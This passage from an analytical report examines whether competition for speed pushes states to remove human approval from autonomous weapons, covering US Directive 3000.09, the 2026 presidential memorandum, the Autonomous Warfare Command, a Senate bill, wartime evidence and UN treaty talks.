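The result is less reassuring if a state loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose that a state gets 0 instead of 1 when only its rival has removed the approval step, and that *c* is 1.5. Keeping approval is still better if the rival keeps it (3 against 2.5), but removing it is now better if the rival has removed it (0.5 against 0). Each state therefore does best by matching the other, so a false report that the rival has removed approval could be enough to start the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests a similar effect, though it studies an idealised race to develop AI, not a military confrontation.

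A state may also ignore part of the harm it causes. Suppose removing the approval step gains a state one point from speed, but the resulting accidents do 0.8 points of harm to it and another 0.8 to its rival. The total harm of 1.6 points is larger than the gain, but a government that counts only its own losses will still remove the step.

Both the gain from speed and the harm from accidents depend on the task, so the game does not imply that states will remove approval everywhere. A warship that waits for permission to shoot at each incoming missile may sink. Navies have had automatic modes for shooting at missiles since at least the 1980s, but according to Scharre, crews have not used them widely in combat. A mistaken nuclear launch would do vastly more harm than a few minutes' delay. China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions about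 nuclear weapons, as Horowitz notes, though other governments have no good way to check such promises.

### Why armed forces might keep the approval step

Horowitz gives as much space to reasons why competition for speed may not reduce human control as to reasons for alarm. Armed forces want effective weapons, and serious safety flaws make a weapon less effective. Commanders want control over their weapons, and political leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. In the US military, the difficulty of fully testing critical systems that contain AI is already a major obstacle to adopting them. Faster machines can also give people more time. If software recognises a missile launch a minute earlier, a leader has an extra minute to decide.

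One reply is that armed forces also want secure computers and still have insecure ones. Horowitz answers that a computer system with a security flaw works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm with poor training data may fail even if no enemy attacks it. Poor training data is therefore easier to notice in testing, although testers can only try the situations they think of.

Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology more than they should, and thinks they may trust it less than it deserves as it matures. In the game, governments act on the accident cost they expect, which may differ from the true cost. A government that expects a cost of 0.5 when the true figure is 1.5 removes the approval step by mistake. Years later, with a better system, it may overestimate the cost and keep the step by mistake. On this view, the danger is greatest early, when users are confident but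 have little experience with the technology.

The pressure also depends on how secure a state feels. Horowitz thinks governments are more likely to take risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter for that situation. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Its designers worried that the people who gave approval might be dead, which is a different problem from slow approval.

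Horowitz concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between the two cases. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that no AI arms race existed, but that belief in one could lead competitors to test too little and field unsafe systems.

Armed forces have long been able to let a weapon choose its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy radars without an operator in the early 1990s. It also describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. An operator still decides whether to attack or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Thirty years of such restraint is evidence against a rapid loss of human control, although a policy that keeps a person in the loop is much easier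 to reverse than a design that requires one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

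The directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a human in the loop is not official policy, though senior officers often speak as if it were. When the Pentagon published the revision, Horowitz, who then headed the office for emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

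The directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, so treating it as the Pentagon's rule for all autonomous systems is the other common error. The AI agents that Army Cyber Command is building therefore operate under limits set by the command's own board, and a change to the directive would not affect them unless the Pentagon also removed the exemption.

The directive requires senior officials to review most of the autonomous weapons it covers before development begins and again before the weapons enter service. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the services must train operators to understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily. Operators must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy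 in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

The exceptions show where the Pentagon already accepted that people are too slow. Systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden or massed attack do not need the senior review if a person supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

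Lawfare welcomed the 2023 revision as a step toward balancing speed of adoption with safety. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and security risks. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "appropriate". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague, because the right amount of human judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The rule can therefore sensibly treat a ship's missile defences differently from a drone over a town, but outsiders cannot easily tell when a commander has broken it.

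According to Just Security, the directive suggests that the United States currently authorises no fully autonomous offensive weapons. Nobody has reported their use, but the Pentagon has not directly denied using them.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. (The numbering restarts with each administration, so NSPM-11 is newer than NSPM-13, the 2018 cyber memorandum.)

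By early December, three months after the deadline, there was apparently no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 rules still apply.

The memorandum makes the race argument clearly once, in its opening section. It accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and presents this as a reason to adopt AI faster, but names no country and gives no evidence. If officials believe the accusation, they are in the version of the game where each state copies what it thinks the other is doing.

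But the memorandum's response is faster adoption, and it does not order anyone to remove an approval step. It attributes delay to the bureaucracy of earlier administrations and to dependence on single suppliers. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, so the memorandum does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack.

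Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as putting speed before caution, and notes that it drops several layers of review before deployment. The article suggests that the new directive might relax the rules for lower-risk autonomy but keep human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal weapons. The 2023 directive does not require a human in the loop, so the Pentagon would have to add that requirement.

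The Pentagon's treatment of its suppliers is stronger evidence that it wants fewer restrictions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a new policy requires AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using the models in these ways, but not that any weapon was about to use them or that reaction speed was the reason.

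### A new command and a Senate bill

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service would also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

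The stated purpose of the new four-star command for autonomous warfare is mostly to buy drones in large numbers, rather than to direct weapons that fight without people, as its name might suggest. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technological change. The counter-drone memoranda of the same autumn also concern processes for buying and fielding weapons, which Vincent describes as historically lengthy.

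According to a Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" with industry, while "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement does not mention decision time or human approval. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act.

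Large numbers could still reduce human control indirectly, without anyone at the command deciding to loosen it, for example if one operator has to supervise several Hornets at once.

Congress has considered firmer rules. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would turn the phrase about appropriate human judgement into law. It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association lists what this would mean in practice:

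- operators can supervise the system, intervene and stop it
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control
- the system keeps records of how it selected targets
- the Pentagon keeps a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- no AI system may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The draft came mainly from two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also does not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that the systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

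A rule that operators must be able to intervene would be hard to apply to a drone that has lost its radio link. A timer or an automatic abort doesn't let a person take over, though the Pentagon might argue that either satisfies the rule. These provisions were in a committee's draft as of the association's July report, and they will bind the Pentagon only if both houses of Congress pass them and the president signs the bill.

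### Evidence from Russia, Ukraine and China

Russia's V2U attack drone is the clearest sign that a major power has accepted less human control, because later examples had no means of communication. But a drone without a communication link is immune to jamming, so the V2U does not prove that Russia was trying to make decisions faster.

Ukraine kept people in the selection of targets when it attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, although it was fighting for survival and had the technology to hand over more of the decision. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, rank targets by themselves and detonate on impact. The operators had time to choose because the aircraft were parked.

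Most of the evidence about China consists of ideas. Chinese military academics have written about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. American officers and scholars have described the same future as a danger, so writing about it does not mean that China's armed forces plan to remove human approval. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials resumed talks about AI in May 2026.

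### Other reasons for loosening control

Human control could loosen for reasons other than competition for speed. Altmann and Sauer themselves mention two other attractions of autonomous weapons: they need fewer staff, and they can operate without a radio link that an enemy could disrupt or hijack. A rival's promise to keep its own approval step might ease the competition for speed, but it would not remove these other two incentives.

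| Explanation | How it reduces control | Best evidence | Would a rival's promise remove the pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The attack arrives before a person can respond | Missile defence and network defence | Largely, if the rival's weapons became slower as a result |
| Jamming | The operator can no longer see or steer | Terminal guidance in Ukraine | No, unless the rival also stopped jamming |
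| Staff shortages | One person supervises many weapons | Ukraine's shortage of skilled pilots | No |
| Cost | Large numbers of cheap weapons exceed the number of operators | The mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command | No |
| Industrial policy | Officials remove rules that slow purchases | NSPM-11 and the "any lawful use" policy | Only partly, because officials also want a technical lead |

Jamming explains the change in small attack drones in Ukraine better than speed does, because pilots already had permission to attack. For the American policies of 2026, cost and industrial policy are the explanations that best fit the documents. Speed is the most convincing explanation where an incoming weapon or intruder limits the time to respond, as with missiles, fast drones and some network attacks.

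These causes can reinforce one another. A country may buy thousands of drones because they are cheap, and its enemy then has to face hundreds at once. The enemy's crews no longer have time to approve each shot, so they switch to automatic fire. A treaty that dealt only with reaction times would not address the low cost of drones, which led to the time pressure.

### Whether limits set in advance preserve human judgement

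Supporters of advance limits argue that people can exercise judgement without approving each attack. A commander can decide beforehand where a weapon may operate, for how long and against what, with a lawyer present and no immediate emergency. That decision may be more careful than a hurried approval based on a confidence score. The American position on "appropriate" judgement rests on this idea, since it requires people to follow the law, safety rules and doctrine but does not require constant control.

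Critics reply that people can keep formal authority over decisions while having little real influence on them. The Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that the main change is in speed rather than autonomy. Commanders still decide, but software has already filtered the information and ranked the options by confidence. The planners of the strike on Minab had this kind of formal control.

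Limits set in advance also become less useful as the situation changes. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm against a specific tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks in the area, or who would be responsible if it attacked unlawfully.

A longer delay between decision and attack enlarges the area the swarm might have to search. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the swarm might have to search about 560 square kilometres. If the swarm had arrived after five minutes, the area would have been about 35 square kilometres. The commander may know who else is in the smaller area, but probably not in the larger one.

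Scharre also points out that a government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the officer to work out what that means. A machine might not understand the consequences in the same way, so it may need exact limits. If a commander cannot state those limits, the commander has not really made the decision.

Both sides are partly right, and the answer depends on how narrow the limits are. When people authorise a system to shoot down missiles approaching one ship for the next hour, they have already made most of the judgements the situation needs. Permission to attack any armoured vehicle in a district for a week leaves most of those judgements to the machine.

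### Talks at the United Nations

An international agreement could remove the reason to race by letting each state know that its rival is keeping the approval step. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a group of government experts has met since 2017. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text.

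The United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Delegates were still discussing a draft in 2025. By July 2026, according to Just Security, they had made modest progress but had not achieved the core goals, partly because they disagreed about how to define the weapons.

Verification is at least as hard as definition. As Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous drone and a remotely controlled one can look identical. No state wants foreigners to inspect its weapons software, and even if inspectors saw it, the owner could change it back within minutes. In the original game without accident costs, a state that secretly removes approval gains a point each round until its rival finds out. If both states then continue without approval, each gets 2 points a round instead of 3. Quick detection therefore makes cheating a net loss, but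 a state that goes undetected for ten years gains points throughout that time.

Horowitz favours more modest confidence-building measures. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about their deployments of these systems. Sharing information would help most in the version of the game where each state removes the approval step only because it thinks the other has. It would help much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state gains from removing the step even if it knows its rival has kept it.

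Altmann and Sauer want a full ban. To enforce it, they propose that states install a digital "glass box" in each weapon system to record sensor data and every operator command. After a suspected violation, a state would give the encrypted records to an international organisation. This could work for aircraft that return to base, but an attack drone destroys its recorder when it hits the target, and without a link it cannot send the data home first. Investigators could still examine the control station's record of what the operator selected before launch to see at least how much the operator had left to the machine.
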